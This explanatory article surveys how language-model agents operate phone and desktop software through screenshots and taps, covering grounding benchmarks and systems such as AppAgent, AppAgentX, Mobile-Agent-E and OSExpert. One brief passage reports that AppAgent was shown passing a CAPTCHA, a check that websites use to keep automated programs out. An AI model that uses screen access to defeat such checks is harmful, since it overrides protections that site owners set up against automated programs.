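# How language-model agents learn to operate software through its screen

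## What it means for a model to operate software through its screen

A GUI agent is an AI system that uses phone and computer programs through their graphical user interface (GUI), the screens, buttons, menus and fields made for people. On desktop machines, people usually call it a computer-use agent. It is built around a language model that accepts images as well as text. A separate program captures the screen, sends the image and the user's request to the model, carries out the tap or keystroke the model chooses, and captures the screen again. *Efficient GUI Agents* (Bai, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reserves the term "GUI agent" for systems that work in this closed loop. This excludes chatbots that answer one question about a screenshot, and agents that work mainly through command lines or through an application programming interface (API), the set of functions that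 a program offers to other programs.

### Calling an app's functions, or tapping its buttons

The older way for an assistant to use an app, such as Siri on Apple's phones, goes through such functions. In June 2016, Apple (2016) announced that outside developers could connect their apps to Siri for a short list of purposes, including messaging, ride booking, payments and workouts. According to Microsoft's guide for developers, every exchange between Siri and an app had to fall within one of a few fixed "domains". When a user asked for a ride, Siri sent the ride company's app an Intent, a data object with the details of the request, and the app returned a Response describing how it could handle the request. Neither step used the app's buttons. Siri could not use a recipe app, because no domain covered it, and could use a ride company's app only after the company had written the code.

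*AppAgent* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contrasts its phone agent, which taps and swipes on the screen, with Siri, which controls apps through back-end access, meaning their code, data or APIs. An agent that taps and swipes can in principle use any app, because the app's maker need not provide anything beyond the screen that people already use. This matters in practice because many phone apps offer no open API, as *LLM-Powered GUI Agents in Phone Automation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) notes.

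Zhang and colleagues also argue that tapping is better for security and privacy, since the agent needs no deep integration with the system. That argument is weaker, because an agent that works from screenshots receives whatever is on the screen, including private messages, and the model often runs on a company's server. Bai and colleagues list exposed screen content and cloud traffic among the things that practical systems may need to minimize.

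Meanwhile, many more apps can offer function calls. *Siri AI Open to “All” Developers* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a November 2026 announcement from Apple that, in a preview for developers, any app may now offer its own actions to Siri through its App Intents framework, whatever the app is for. The developer still has to build those actions. An agent that taps the screen can operate an app without them, but Siri cannot.

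### From scripts to general models

Programs that press buttons are much older than language models. Liu and colleagues describe testing tools that tapped an app at random to see whether it would crash, and apps such as Tasker on Android and Shortcuts on the iPhone, which run if-then rules that the user sets up. Offices used "robotic process automation", software that records a worker's clicks and replays them. Somebody had to repair the recordings whenever an app's layout changed.

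Language models that accept images made another approach possible, and research agents such as AppAgent followed in 2023. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released a beta of computer use in October 2024, and by the end of that month Furze (2024) had called it the next ChatGPT moment in *Claude Computer Use*. TechPowerUp's *Anthropic Develops AI Model That Can Use Computers, Updates Claude 3.5 Sonnet* described an experimental feature that looked at the screen, moved the cursor, clicked and typed, but made "dumb" mistakes. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released a web agent called Operator in January 2025. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) presents the specialized model behind Operator. Google also released a separate model for computer use, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, in October 2025, and Willison (2025) tried it the day it was released.

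By September 2026 OpenAI had made computer use a headline feature of its general model, GPT-6 Astra. The commercial reason, according to Franzen (2026) in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, is that developers no longer have to build a dedicated API integration for each application. Kim (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra and the Fourth Exponential*, quotes OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman as saying that Astra can do "anything a human can do with a computer without an API". Kim had found a similar OpenAI product too slow and clumsy a year earlier, but reports that Astra handled basic spreadsheet tasks with ease. However, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, observed that computer use was still not a mainstream part of most people's work.

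### One turn of the loop

Suppose a user asks a phone agent to set an alarm for 6:30. The program surrounding the model captures a screenshot of the phone's home screen. It may also fetch the accessibility tree, a text list of the screen's elements that the operating system makes for tools such as screen readers. On Android, agents often read this list as an XML file. The entry for the clock icon might give its type, label and position, and indicate that it responds to taps. All of this goes into the model's prompt, along with the request, a summary of any earlier steps and a description of the actions the model may choose from.

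The model writes some reasoning (alarms are probably in the Clock app, and its icon is at the bottom of the screen) and then an action, "tap the Clock icon". The program turns that line of text into a touch, and Clock opens. The program then sends the model a second screenshot. If the user last set a timer, the app may open on the timer tab, so the next action must be a tap on "Alarm", not the plus sign. A recorded script would go wrong here. The loop repeats for the plus sign, the hour, the minutes and the save button, until the model chooses an action that means it has finished.

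Bai and colleagues compress this into one line:

$$a_t \sim \pi(g, o_t, m_t)$$

Here $g$ is the user's goal, $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$ (a screenshot, a tree or both), $m_t$ is any record the agent has kept of earlier steps, and $a_t$ is the next action. The policy $\pi$ is the rule for choosing that action, in practice the language model with its prompt. The symbol $\sim$ means that the model draws its action from a probability distribution, so two runs from the same screen can differ.

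The action space is the fixed set of actions the model may take. On a phone, it usually includes taps, swipes, typing and a "go back" command; a desktop adds dragging and keyboard shortcuts. Designers can choose actions that simplify the task. AppAgent, for example, enters a whole string of text in one action instead of tapping each key on the on-screen keyboard.

Designers also choose whether the model receives text describing the interface, a screenshot, or both. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues, 2024) compared the HTML of a single web page, the code behind it, with a screenshot. The HTML contained 423 elements and would have taken up 186,490 tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads text. The screenshot took up 1,445. The HTML also lacked whatever was inside the images. Text does list the controls one by one, which a screenshot does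 not. But accessibility trees are often incomplete or don't match what is on the screen, according to Bai and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues add that tools for parsing the interface often fail on non-standard Android controls. Some agents therefore use both text and screenshots.

### Finding the place to tap

Once the model has chosen an action, such as tapping the plus sign, the system has to find the exact place on the screen that the action refers to. This is called grounding.

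An agent can name its target by pixel coordinates. In *OSWorld* (2024), a set of desktop tasks for testing agents, a typical action is a right click at the point (300, 540). Alternatively, the surrounding program can draw a numbered label on each element it finds in the tree. The model then answers "tap 7", and the program looks up that element's position. With labels, the model doesn't have to work out coordinates, but a control that is missing from the tree gets no label. Coordinates work for anything on the screen, provided that the model gets them right.

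Early models mostly could not ground their actions, meaning find the screen element they intended to use. In the AppAgent paper, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 did far better on phone tasks with numbered labels than with raw coordinates. Zheng and colleagues separated grounding from planning by testing GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model with vision, on live websites. The model described each action in words, such as a click on the "Find Your Truck" button of a car rental site, and a person carried it out. GPT-4V completed 51.1% of the tasks this way. In tests on saved web pages, where software had to work out which element the model meant, the best method was a multiple-choice question listing the candidate elements as text from the HTML, but it still fell 20 to 30% short of human grounding. Numbered labels did badly in these tests because GPT-4V would often describe the right button and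 then give the number of a different one. They had helped in AppAgent because the alternative there was raw coordinates, which are harder still.

Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) tested grounding on its own in *ScreenSpot-Pro*. People with at least five years' experience of programs such as Photoshop and AutoCAD took screenshots during their ordinary work, wrote an instruction for each one and marked its target with a box, producing 1,581 test items. A model passes an item if the point it gives falls inside the box. The average target covers 0.07% of the screenshot, which on a 1920 by 1080 screen would be a square about 38 pixels wide. The best model at the time hit 18.9% of the targets. GPT-4o, then a leading general model from OpenAI, hit 0.8%.

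Icons were much harder to find than text, with the best model locating 4.0% of the icons and 28.1% of the text targets. Li and colleagues suggest that icons in professional software carry meanings that rarely appear in the web data models learn from. Resolution was the other obstacle, since one of the models worked with images of only 448 by 448 pixels, which makes a small button almost invisible. Cropping the picture around the model's first guess and asking again raised the best score from 18.9% to 40.2%. The score reached 48.1% when GPT-4o proposed which parts of the screen to search. GPT-4o could locate almost none of the targets on its own, but it had a good idea of where a control such as a delete button usually sits.

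The best models have largely overcome this weakness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports ScreenSpot-Pro scores of 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra and 87.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

### The task in symbols

Researchers usually describe the task as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of step-by-step decisions under incomplete information. *OSWorld* gives it five parts, illustrated here with the alarm task. The state $s_t$ is everything about the phone at step $t$, including the saved alarms, the volume, and the programs running in the background. The observation $o_t$ is the part of the state that the agent receives, typically one screenshot. The action $a_t$ is a tap or a keystroke. The transition function $T$ gives the next state, $s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)$, and represents how the phone's software responds to the action. The reward $R$ is 1 if an alarm for 6:30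 exists at the end and 0 if it does not.

*OS-MAP* (2025), another desktop test suite, gives that score only once, when the agent declares that it is done or has failed, or runs out of steps. OSWorld also allows fractions for partial success and rewards an agent that correctly declares a task impossible. A single score at the end is simple to define but hard to learn from, because it doesn't show which of twenty actions went wrong.

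OSWorld and OS-MAP define $T$ as a deterministic function, while *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) makes it random. The random version seems closer to real phone use, where a notification may cover a button just before the agent taps it.

The words "partially observable" matter more. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) splits the state into the observation and a hidden remainder, $s_t = (h_t, o_t)$, and the hidden part can change without a visible trace. After an agent copies a phone number, the screen may look exactly as it did before, and the only evidence of what is on the clipboard is the record that the agent copied it. An alarm can sit in the list, apparently correct, with its sound switched off on another screen. The policy therefore has to work from the history:

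$$\pi(a_t \mid o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_t)$$

This is the probability of each possible action, given every observation and action so far. The formula does not include the state itself. *Lost in Recovery* points out that it also does not specify how to recover once an early mistake has put the device in a state from which the agent can no longer finish the task.

Keeping the full history takes a lot of memory. Bai and colleagues cite a finding that five screenshots can take more than 80 gigabytes on the processors that run the model. Many agents instead keep written summaries or compressed versions of earlier screens, and they may permanently lose a detail that the summary omits.

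### How much back-end access remains

GUI agents work "without back-end access" to varying degrees. The purest GUI agent receives pixels and returns mouse movements and keystrokes. The agent in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) comes close, since its only view of the computer is the current screenshot. AppAgent reads an XML list of elements alongside the screenshot and controls the phone through a command-line interface, neither of which a person using the phone needs. The web agent of Zheng and colleagues reads a page's HTML and acts through Playwright, a developer's tool for controlling browsers.

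*HybridCUA* (2026) goes further by letting its agent send either mouse and keyboard code or direct commands to the operating system. The agent receives the text output of those commands along with a screenshot. Such an agent could rename a hundred files without opening a window, which is back-end access to the files even if no app provides the agent with a function to call.

Designers replace some screen actions with programs to save time and money. ActionEngine, a system in the survey by Bai and colleagues, turns frequent sequences of screen actions into small programs that run without new planning at each step. This cut the cost from $0.71 to $0.06 and the time from 237.5 seconds to 118.3.

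All of these arrangements operate software from the outside, in the sense that the maker of an app does not have to write a function for the agent. They still depend on other people's work. An accessibility tree is only as good as the labels developers put into it, and an agent on a phone needs the operating system's permission to read the screen and send taps.

### Notes or weights

Every app has its own icons and logic. An agent can keep what it learns about them in text that the model reads while it works, or in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does with its input.

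AppAgent keeps written notes on what an app's controls do and leaves GPT-4's weights unchanged. People can also supply the text. The agent in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* gets an illustrated tutorial along with its task. Apple's November 2026 preview lets developers add "skills", which are files of written instructions for Siri, to their apps. According to the journalist Federico Viticci, whom Tsai quotes, the assistant starts with only the name and a short description of each skill and loads the full text when needed. OpenAI instead changed the weights of Operator's model through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well.

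Zheng and colleagues compared a small model trained on recorded web tasks, FLAN-T5-XL, with GPT-4V, which worked from its prompt without any such training. FLAN-T5-XL got 53.5% of steps right on new tasks at websites from its training data, and 41.1% at other websites. GPT-4V showed no drop, scoring 61.9% and 65.0%. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4V was already a much more capable model and people did its grounding in these runs. Still, the results fit the expectation that training on particular sites helps mainly on those sites.

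A person can read notes, correct a wrong line, or throw a page away when the app changes. Notes can also move from one model to another. But they take up room in the prompt at every step, and they help only if the model applies them properly. Knowledge in the weights doesn't have to be looked up, but nobody can open the model and check what it has learned about one button, and an update to the app may require more training. Designers can combine the two by training the model to use screens in general and giving it notes on the details of a single app.

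## How AppAgent learns an app by trying it and taking notes

AppAgent set the pattern for phone agents that learn an app by writing notes about it. Zhang and colleagues at Tencent, a Chinese technology company, released it in December 2023 and published the paper at CHI 2025, a conference on human-computer interaction. In the exploration phase, the agent tries an app's controls, or watches a person use them, and writes a short description of what each one does. In the deployment phase, it carries out a user's tasks with those descriptions in its prompt.

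### Numbered labels and six actions

At each step, the agent receives a screenshot with numbered labels and an XML file listing the elements that respond to touch. The surrounding program also gives every element an identifier. It uses the resource ID, the developer's internal name for the element, if the XML file contains one. Otherwise it combines the element's class (such as button or text field), size and content. A button's number can change over time, but the identifier lets the program recognize it as the same button.

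GPT-4 can choose from six actions. It can tap a numbered element, press it for one second, or swipe on it in one of four directions over a short, medium or long distance. It can also enter a whole string of text, go back to the previous page, or exit when it judges the task complete.

Because AppAgent uses only simple actions, it can't do some things people do on phones. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't make multi-touch or irregular gestures, so it can't pinch a map to zoom in. In January 2024, they added an optional grid that the agent can lay over the screen to tap or swipe anywhere, even on elements without a number.

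### Writing a note

According to the instructions that Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) published with the code, exploration begins when a person names an app and gives the agent a task in it. Take an invented example, in which the app is a map and the task is to switch to the satellite view. The agent receives a screenshot with an unfamiliar icon of stacked squares, numbered 7, and taps it. The program captures a second screenshot, and GPT-4 compares the two. The first showed only the map. In the second, a panel has appeared with buttons for satellite, terrain and traffic. GPT-4 then writes a note:

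> Tapping this button opens a panel for choosing the type of map and for showing traffic.

The program stores the note under the button's identifier. The agent might later tap the same button while the panel is open, closing the panel. GPT-4 then has the old note and the new pair of screenshots, and can revise the note to explain that the button both opens and closes the panel.

If a tap leads to a page that seems unrelated to the app's main purpose, such as an advertisement, the agent goes back and stops exploring in that direction. Exploration ends when the agent completes the task or, in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, after 40 steps.

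AppAgent contrasts exploring an app by working towards a task with searching it systematically. A depth-first search follows one chain of screens to its end before trying another, and a breadth-first search tries every control on a screen before going deeper. Either would spend many steps on pages that users seldom need. Working towards a task takes fewer steps and lets GPT-4 apply its existing knowledge of interfaces, for example that a magnifying glass usually means search. Fewer steps also saved money, which mattered in 2023, when each request to GPT-4 cost around $0.03. If every step needed one request to choose an action and another to compare the screenshots, 40 steps would cost about $2.40.

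But the agent learns nothing about controls it had no reason to touch during the task, so Zhang and colleagues advise users to give it a broader range of tasks to explore. OSExpert, the subject of the next section, explores a program without being given a task.

When AppAgent learns from a person, the user chooses the actions. The program numbers the elements on the screen, and the user enters an action and its target at each step, then types "stop" to finish. The agent writes notes only on the elements the user acted on, which keeps it away from irrelevant pages. A record of a person using an app this way is called a demonstration. A later section covers other systems that learn from people differently.

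### How a note changes a decision

A few days later, the user of the map app asks whether traffic is heavy on the way to the airport. The program captures the screen and adds its stored notes on the elements shown there to the prompt. The icon of stacked squares is now number 4.

Without a note, GPT-4 might reasonably type "traffic" into the search box and get a list of businesses with that word in their names. The note gives it a reason to tap number 4 instead. The agent wrote the note while looking for the satellite view, but it also helps with a question about traffic. Being able to reuse notes for other tasks is the main advantage of describing controls and not just recording a route.

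Otherwise, the deployment phase is the usual loop of screenshot, reasoning and action. GPT-4 still chooses each action, so it can ignore or misapply a note.

### What the notes added

Zhang and colleagues wrote 50 tasks for ten apps: Google Maps, Twitter, Telegram, YouTube, Spotify, Yelp, Gmail, Temu, Clock and the photo editor Lightroom. They measured success on the 45 tasks in the other nine apps, leaving out Lightroom because photo editing has no definite end point. An agent that had not completed a task within ten steps failed it.

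Zhang and colleagues compared five versions, all using GPT-4. The success rate is the share of tasks an agent completes in full. The table also gives the average number of steps in successful attempts and a score they call reward, which is higher the closer the agent's final page is to the goal.

| Actions | Notes | Tasks completed (of 45) | Success rate | Reward | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
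| Raw coordinates | None | 1 | 2.2% | 0.6 | 4.0 |
| Simplified | None | 22 | 48.9% | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| Simplified | From the agent's exploration | 33 | 73.3% | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| Simplified | From demonstrations | 38 | 84.4% | 4.7 | 5.1 |
| Simplified | Handwritten | 43 | 95.6% | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Simplifying the actions helped the agent more than its own notes did. Replacing raw coordinates with numbered elements let it complete 21 more tasks before it had learned anything about a particular app. Compared with simplified actions alone, notes from exploration added 11 tasks, notes from demonstrations added 16, and handwritten notes added 21.

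The agent completed 43 tasks with handwritten notes, which shows that GPT-4 could plan and carry out nearly all of these tasks once it had a good description of the controls. It completed only 33 with its own notes because they were incomplete or less useful than a person's.

For Lightroom, Zhang and colleagues prepared five photos with faults such as low contrast or overexposure. They told the agent to fix each image "until it looks good to you", without naming the fault, and asked people to rank the results from three versions of the agent. If the versions had been equally good, each would have averaged a rank of about 2. GPT-4 without notes averaged 2.30, the version with notes from demonstrations 1.95, and the version with handwritten notes 1.75. The notes seem to have helped, but with only five photos, the difference between 1.95 and 2.30 is weak evidence. Zhang and colleagues don't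 report a ranking for notes from the agent's own exploration.

On average, the agent used 2.4 editing tools per photo without notes, 5.8 with notes from demonstrations, and 4.0 with handwritten notes. So notes led the agent to try more of the app's functions, but the version that used the most tools did not produce the best photos.

### Reasons for caution

The agent completed five more tasks with notes from demonstrations than with notes from exploration, which is too small a difference to show that demonstrations are better. The evidence would be strongest if the agent with demonstration notes completed every task the other did, plus five more. Even then, if the two kinds of notes were equally good, all five tasks would favor the same kind one time in sixteen by chance. Any task completed only with exploration notes would weaken the evidence further. The reward scores favor exploration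 instead, 5.1 to 4.7. The gain of 11 tasks from exploration notes over no notes is better evidence that exploration notes help. In the same best case, chance would produce a difference that large about one time in a thousand.

A larger problem is that Zhang and colleagues don't say whether the agent explored with the same tasks it was tested on. The agent explores by attempting a task and stops when it succeeds. If it was then tested on the same task, 73.3% would be its score after up to 40 steps of practice on that task. Such practice would still be useful for repeating a weekly chore, but the score would show little about whether notes from one task help with another, as in the map example. In their instructions, they describe a demonstration as showing the agent "a similar task", but they don't specify how similar the tasks in the experiment were.

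Zhang and colleagues wanted an agent that could learn unfamiliar apps, but they tested it mostly on very well-known ones, which GPT-4's training data probably covered. Notes might help more in an obscure app, where the model has less training data to draw on, but the agent might also explore that app badly for the same reason.

The agent's notes can also be wrong. GPT-4 infers what a control does from two screenshots, so it misses effects that are late or invisible. If the map's panel takes three seconds to load, the two screenshots may look the same, and the agent may conclude that the button does nothing. A "copy link" button may work without changing anything on the screen. Revision helps only if the agent touches the control again, and it has little reason to touch a control it has noted as useless. Zhang and colleagues did not report how many notes were wrong, but they advise users to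 read the notes and correct any inaccurate descriptions.

Notes can also become outdated when an app is updated. Zhang and colleagues argue that an agent working through the screen can adapt when an app's interface changes. This is plausible for how GPT-4 reads a new screen, but less so for the notes. If an update changed a button's resource ID, or the size of a button that has no resource ID, the button would get a new identifier and the program would no longer find its note. An update that changed the button's function but kept its identifier would be worse, because the agent would be told what the button used to do as if it were still true. The experiments did not include an updated app.

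Other researchers have tested AppAgent, but often without the notes. In *SPA-Bench*, Chen, Yuen and colleagues (2024) compared several phone agents on a common set of tasks in English and Chinese apps. They ran AppAgent without its exploration phase, and it completed 34.0% of the single-app tasks in English, 24.7% of those in Chinese, and none of the tasks that involved several apps. They think notes would likely have helped. The results therefore test GPT-based tapping on labelled elements and don't show how much the notes help.

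### The claim about security and privacy

Zhang and colleagues are partly right that tapping is safer because it needs no deep system integration. An agent limited to taps can do only what the screen allows, one action at a time, and a person could in principle watch it.

To use AppAgent, a person had to turn on USB debugging in Android's developer options and connect the phone to a computer, so that AppAgent could control the phone through Android Debug Bridge, a tool for developers. Zhang and colleagues also published a video of AppAgent passing a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep automated programs out. Agents that use the screen as a person does can therefore get past some protections against automated programs.

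The paper's experiments did not test security or privacy. Later sections describe tests in which on-screen content misled agents, and a dispute in China over who may let an agent into an app.

### AppAgent v2 finds more of the screen

Chi Zhang, who led the AppAgent project, also worked on two successors. One of them, *AppAgent v2* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, August 2024), addresses the elements that had no number, such as icons that an app's developers had drawn themselves. It adds software that recognizes text and icons in the screenshot. The agent uses this software only when no element from the XML file will work, because a picture doesn't show whether an icon responds to touch, and an agent relying on pictures alone may waste steps tapping decorations.

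During exploration, the agent now checks after each action whether the result matched its intention and moved the task forward, and it keeps a list of useless actions to avoid repeating them. In deployment, it retrieves the relevant notes from a structured store and can update them as it works. The agent hands control back to the user for passwords and payments. This protects the user more concretely than the original argument about system integration, though it depends on the agent recognizing a sensitive screen.

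On AppAgent's own tasks, the new version completed 84.4% with notes from its own exploration and 93.3% with notes from a person's. If the test again had 45 tasks, it completed 38 and 42, compared with 33 and 38 for the original. The new version thus did as well with notes from its own exploration as the original did with notes from human demonstrations.

For short tasks in familiar apps, an agent that reads the screen well seems not to need notes. Li and colleagues ran AppAgent v2 without notes on Mobile-Eval, a set of 33 tasks in common apps such as Gmail, Chrome and YouTube. It completed all 33, whereas Mobile-Agent, the system introduced with Mobile-Eval, had completed 28. The tasks took a person about four to six steps on average.

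Notes remain useful when the screen gives no sign of a control. Li and colleagues mention the hidden control that speeds up a video when the user presses on the picture, which has no visible button. The agent may also confuse an element's label with a number shown on the element, such as the digit on a calculator key. Li and colleagues suggest that manual exploration and notes can reduce such errors.

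### AppAgentX turns repeated steps into shortcuts

Even with excellent notes, an agent has to reason about every tap. To search for a song, it calls the model three times, to tap the search box, type the title, and press the search button. *AppAgentX* (Jiang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent turn such a sequence into one action.

AppAgentX records each attempt as a chain of pages, linked by the elements the agent used to move between them. It splits the chain into overlapping triples of a page, an action and the next page. The language model describes the pages and elements in these triples, much as AppAgent did, and merges descriptions of the same page. It then looks for repeated actions that require little thought. If it finds some, it writes a shortcut that lists the taps and text entries in order and describes when to use it.

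Jiang and colleagues write the larger action space as

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{evolved}} = \mathcal{A}_{\text{basic}} \cup \{\tilde{a}\}$$

Here $\mathcal{A}_{\text{basic}}$ contains the ordinary actions (tap, long press, swipe, text and back), and $\tilde{a}$ is a new action that combines several of them, such as "search". The symbol $\cup$ means the agent keeps the old actions and adds the new one.

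Later, the program compares pictures of the elements on the current screen with those it has stored. If a matching element belongs to a shortcut, the model checks whether the shortcut suits the task and fills in details such as the title of the song. The phone then performs the whole sequence. If the match is wrong or the app responds unexpectedly, the agent goes back to choosing one action at a time. The matching uses only images, so AppAgentX no longer depends on the XML file.

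Jiang and colleagues repeated AppAgent's test with GPT-4o, a newer model than the original GPT-4, and ran each task five times. Without any memory, the model succeeded in 16.9% of attempts. Notes on elements, as in AppAgent, raised this to 69.7%, close to the 73.3% that Zhang and colleagues had found. Recording the chain of pages gave 70.8%, and shortcuts 71.4%. Shortcuts had almost no effect on success, but they cut the average time for a task from about three and a half minutes to one and a half, because the agent took fewer steps (5.7 instead of 9.1) and spent less time on each (16 seconds instead of 23). The number of tokens fell from 9,260 to 4,940.

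The 16.9% is odd, because GPT-4 scored 48.9% without notes in the original test. The two no-notes conditions cannot have been equivalent. Notes appear to add about 24 percentage points over the original baseline and 53 over this one.

AppAgentX completed more tasks than AppAgent on three larger sets: 88.2% against 46.3% on DroidTask, 62.5% against 41.7% on AndroidWorld, and 39.3% against 10.3% on Android Agent Arena. These tests compared whole systems, and shortcuts had changed the success rate little in the more controlled test, so other differences between the systems may explain much of the gain. The scores are also out of date. Midscene, a project that makes software for automating interfaces, reports completing 93.1% of the AndroidWorld tasks on the first attempt with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash.

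### Mobile-Agent-E keeps both notes and shortcuts

Researchers at the University of Illinois and Alibaba published a related design, *Mobile-Agent-E* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), two months before AppAgentX. It divides the work among several copies of a model with different prompts. One makes the overall plan, another chooses the next action, a third checks whether the action worked, and a fourth records facts such as prices that the agent will need later.

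After each task, two more copies review what happened. One writes "tips", general lessons in plain language. The other writes shortcuts, each with a precondition that the screen must satisfy. For instance, one shortcut taps a text box, types and presses enter. It requires a text box on the current screen and saves two rounds of looking and reasoning. After 25 tasks, the version with GPT-4o had proposed 55 tips and six shortcuts of its own.

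Those 25 tasks were harder than AppAgent's. They needed 14.56 operations on average, and 19 of them involved more than one app. Since many had no single right answer, Wang and colleagues gave partial credit, scoring each agent by the average share of a task's checklist that it fulfilled. The published task list, *mobile eval e*, includes a request for the best-rated Korean restaurant in Champaign, Illinois, that is open after 9 pm. An agent that opened Maps, searched for Korean restaurants, checked one rating and then stopped would fulfil three of the six items on the checklist and score 50%.

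With GPT-4o, Mobile-Agent-E's average score rose from 75.1% to 86.9% when it could learn from earlier tasks. The gain was 7.5 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only 0.3 with Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the benefit depended on the model that wrote and applied the lessons. AppAgent scored 25.2%, but the comparison favors Mobile-Agent-E because Wang and colleagues left out AppAgent's exploration phase, which did not fit their test, and gave it some starting tips instead.

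Tips seem to have contributed much of the improvement. In attempts that used no newly written shortcuts, the score with GPT-4o still rose from 79.7% to 87.5%. This agrees with AppAgentX's finding that shortcuts mostly saved time.

This test has a weakness similar to the one in AppAgent's. The agent worked through five related tasks in a row, and while writing its lessons it could read the requests for the remaining tasks, so it could tailor its notes to them. A real assistant might know that its user often orders food, but not the exact wording of next week's request.

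Wang and colleagues also found that the agent sometimes wrote faulty shortcuts, or used a correct one when its precondition was not met. These errors can do more damage than a wrong note. If a wrong note leads to a bad tap, the agent gets a new screenshot and can go back. A shortcut performs several actions before the model chooses again, so the agent may already have typed the text into the wrong field and pressed enter.

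## How OSExpert maps a program before it is given work

OSExpert explores a desktop program without being given a task, unlike AppAgent. It tries the program's functions one by one and saves the action sequences that work, along with a record of what it could not get to work. Researchers at the University of Illinois and the Stevens Institute of Technology released it in March 2026. *OSExpert* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that today's computer-use agents need this kind of exploration because they have trained mostly on people's demonstrations in about 100 digital environments. That training gives them little detailed knowledge of any one program, and what they learn transfers poorly when an interface changes.

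### Following one branch to its end

Before the search begins, a planning model infers the program's purpose from its opening screen and decides whether the program needs content to work on, such as a short text document or a two-column table. It then lists the main controls, with an entry for each top-level menu. It gives no separate entry to toolbar buttons that the agent will reach anyway while exploring a menu, and it leaves out logos and other decoration.

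Each entry goes onto a stack, a list from which the agent always takes the newest item. An item holds the actions that lead to a screen and an instruction for what to try there. In a hypothetical word processor, the newest item might be "click the Insert menu". The agent takes it off the stack, restarts the program and clicks Insert, which opens a menu. A feedback model compares screenshots from before and after the click and classifies the outcome as intermediate, because the click made sense but hasn't completed any function. The planning model then adds an item for each option in the menu, such as "Image" and "Table", and stores the click on Insert with each one.

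The agent takes the newest item, "Table". It restarts the program, replays the click on Insert, and clicks Table, which opens a dialog for entering the number of rows and columns. The dialog is also an intermediate state, so the agent adds another item to the stack for filling it in and pressing OK. When a table appears in the document, the feedback model classifies the path as finished, and the agent saves it as a skill.

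The remaining outcome is an error. The agent may have carried out a sensible instruction badly, for example by selecting the wrong words, or the instruction may have made no sense on that screen, such as clicking Bold with no text selected. The agent uses the feedback model's explanation of the error to revise its plan or action, then tries again. If all four retries fail, it records the failure and moves on.

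New items go on top of the stack, so the agent searches depth-first and finishes the Insert menu before returning to the File menu. Suppose every screen offers ten options and every function takes three steps. A depth-first search finishes its first function on the third attempt and never has more than 28 items waiting. A breadth-first search tries all 110 one-step and two-step paths before it finishes any function, and it has up to 1,000 items waiting. Liu and colleagues chose depth-first search for these reasons. If the money runs out halfway, the agent still has some complete skills, although most of them may come from one part of the program.

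Some evidence suggests that an agent should explore a program broadly before exploring it deeply. *RSIAgent* (2026) compared the two kinds of exploration on four desktop tasks, including repairing a spreadsheet and editing audio. On average, the agent passed 74.5% of a task's checkpoints when it explored broadly and then deeply, 65.5% with broad exploration alone, and 56.5% with deep exploration alone. On two of the tasks, the agent did worse with deep exploration alone than with no exploration. This evidence is weak because it covers only four tasks and RSIAgent's deep stage is a different procedure from OSExpert's search.

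### What it costs to start again each time

In the example with ten options per screen and a depth of three, there are 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 paths to try. If the agent could jump straight to any screen, it would need one new action for each, or 1,110 actions. OSExpert instead restarts the program and replays the stored actions, so a path of length $d$ costs $d$ actions:

$$\sum_{d=1}^{3} d \cdot 10^{d} = 10 + 200 + 3{,}000 = 3{,}210$$

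Replay almost triples the work here, and a fourth level of menus would raise the total to 43,210 actions.

Liu and colleagues estimate the exploration time as $M \times N \times T_{\text{node}}$, where $N$ is the number of functions, $M$ is the average number of steps to reach one, and $T_{\text{node}}$ is the average time per screen explored. They describe this growth as linear, which is true with respect to the number of functions, but that number can grow tenfold with each level of menus, and replay makes $T_{\text{node}}$ larger for deeper screens.

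Real programs don't have ten useful options at every point, so the actual searches were smaller. OSExpert explored 415 nodes, or points in the search, to cover all of MiniWord, a small text editor that Liu and colleagues wrote. It explored only selected menus and tools in GIMP, an open-source image editor (721 nodes), and LibreOffice Writer, a word processor (210 nodes). Exploration with GPT-5 cost about $20 to $50 per program, and Liu and colleagues expect complete coverage of a large program to cost much more.

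An agent can return to a screen with fewer actions if the state of the whole machine has been saved. *OS-Wizard* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) stores snapshots of a virtual computer at screens that look like good starting points for further exploration. To return to a deeper screen, it loads the nearest snapshot above it and replays only the remaining actions, checking each screen against its recorded screenshot. OS-Wizard saves every first-level screen and two of every ten at the second level. In the example above, that would cut the 3,210 actions to 1,910, but the snapshots take up storage.

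### Turning finished paths into plans

A skill in OSExpert consists of a plan, the actions that carried it out, and a short description of when and how to use it. After the search, the agent proposes tasks that combine several functions, such as inserting a table and then centring it, and adds the resulting procedures to its collection.

OSExpert uses the collection to train a small language model, Qwen-3-4B, to write a skill's plan from its description. The training uses LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights to a model and leaves the original ones unchanged. Each program needs its own set. When a user makes a request, this planner writes the whole plan at once. A larger model, Qwen-3-VL-8B, still uses the screen to find the right control before each action, but without replanning each time. If the plan fails, the agent goes back to planning step by step, with the relevant skills in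 its prompt.

The collection also includes failures. If a user's request matches a function that the agent repeatedly failed to operate during exploration, the agent stops and reports an error.

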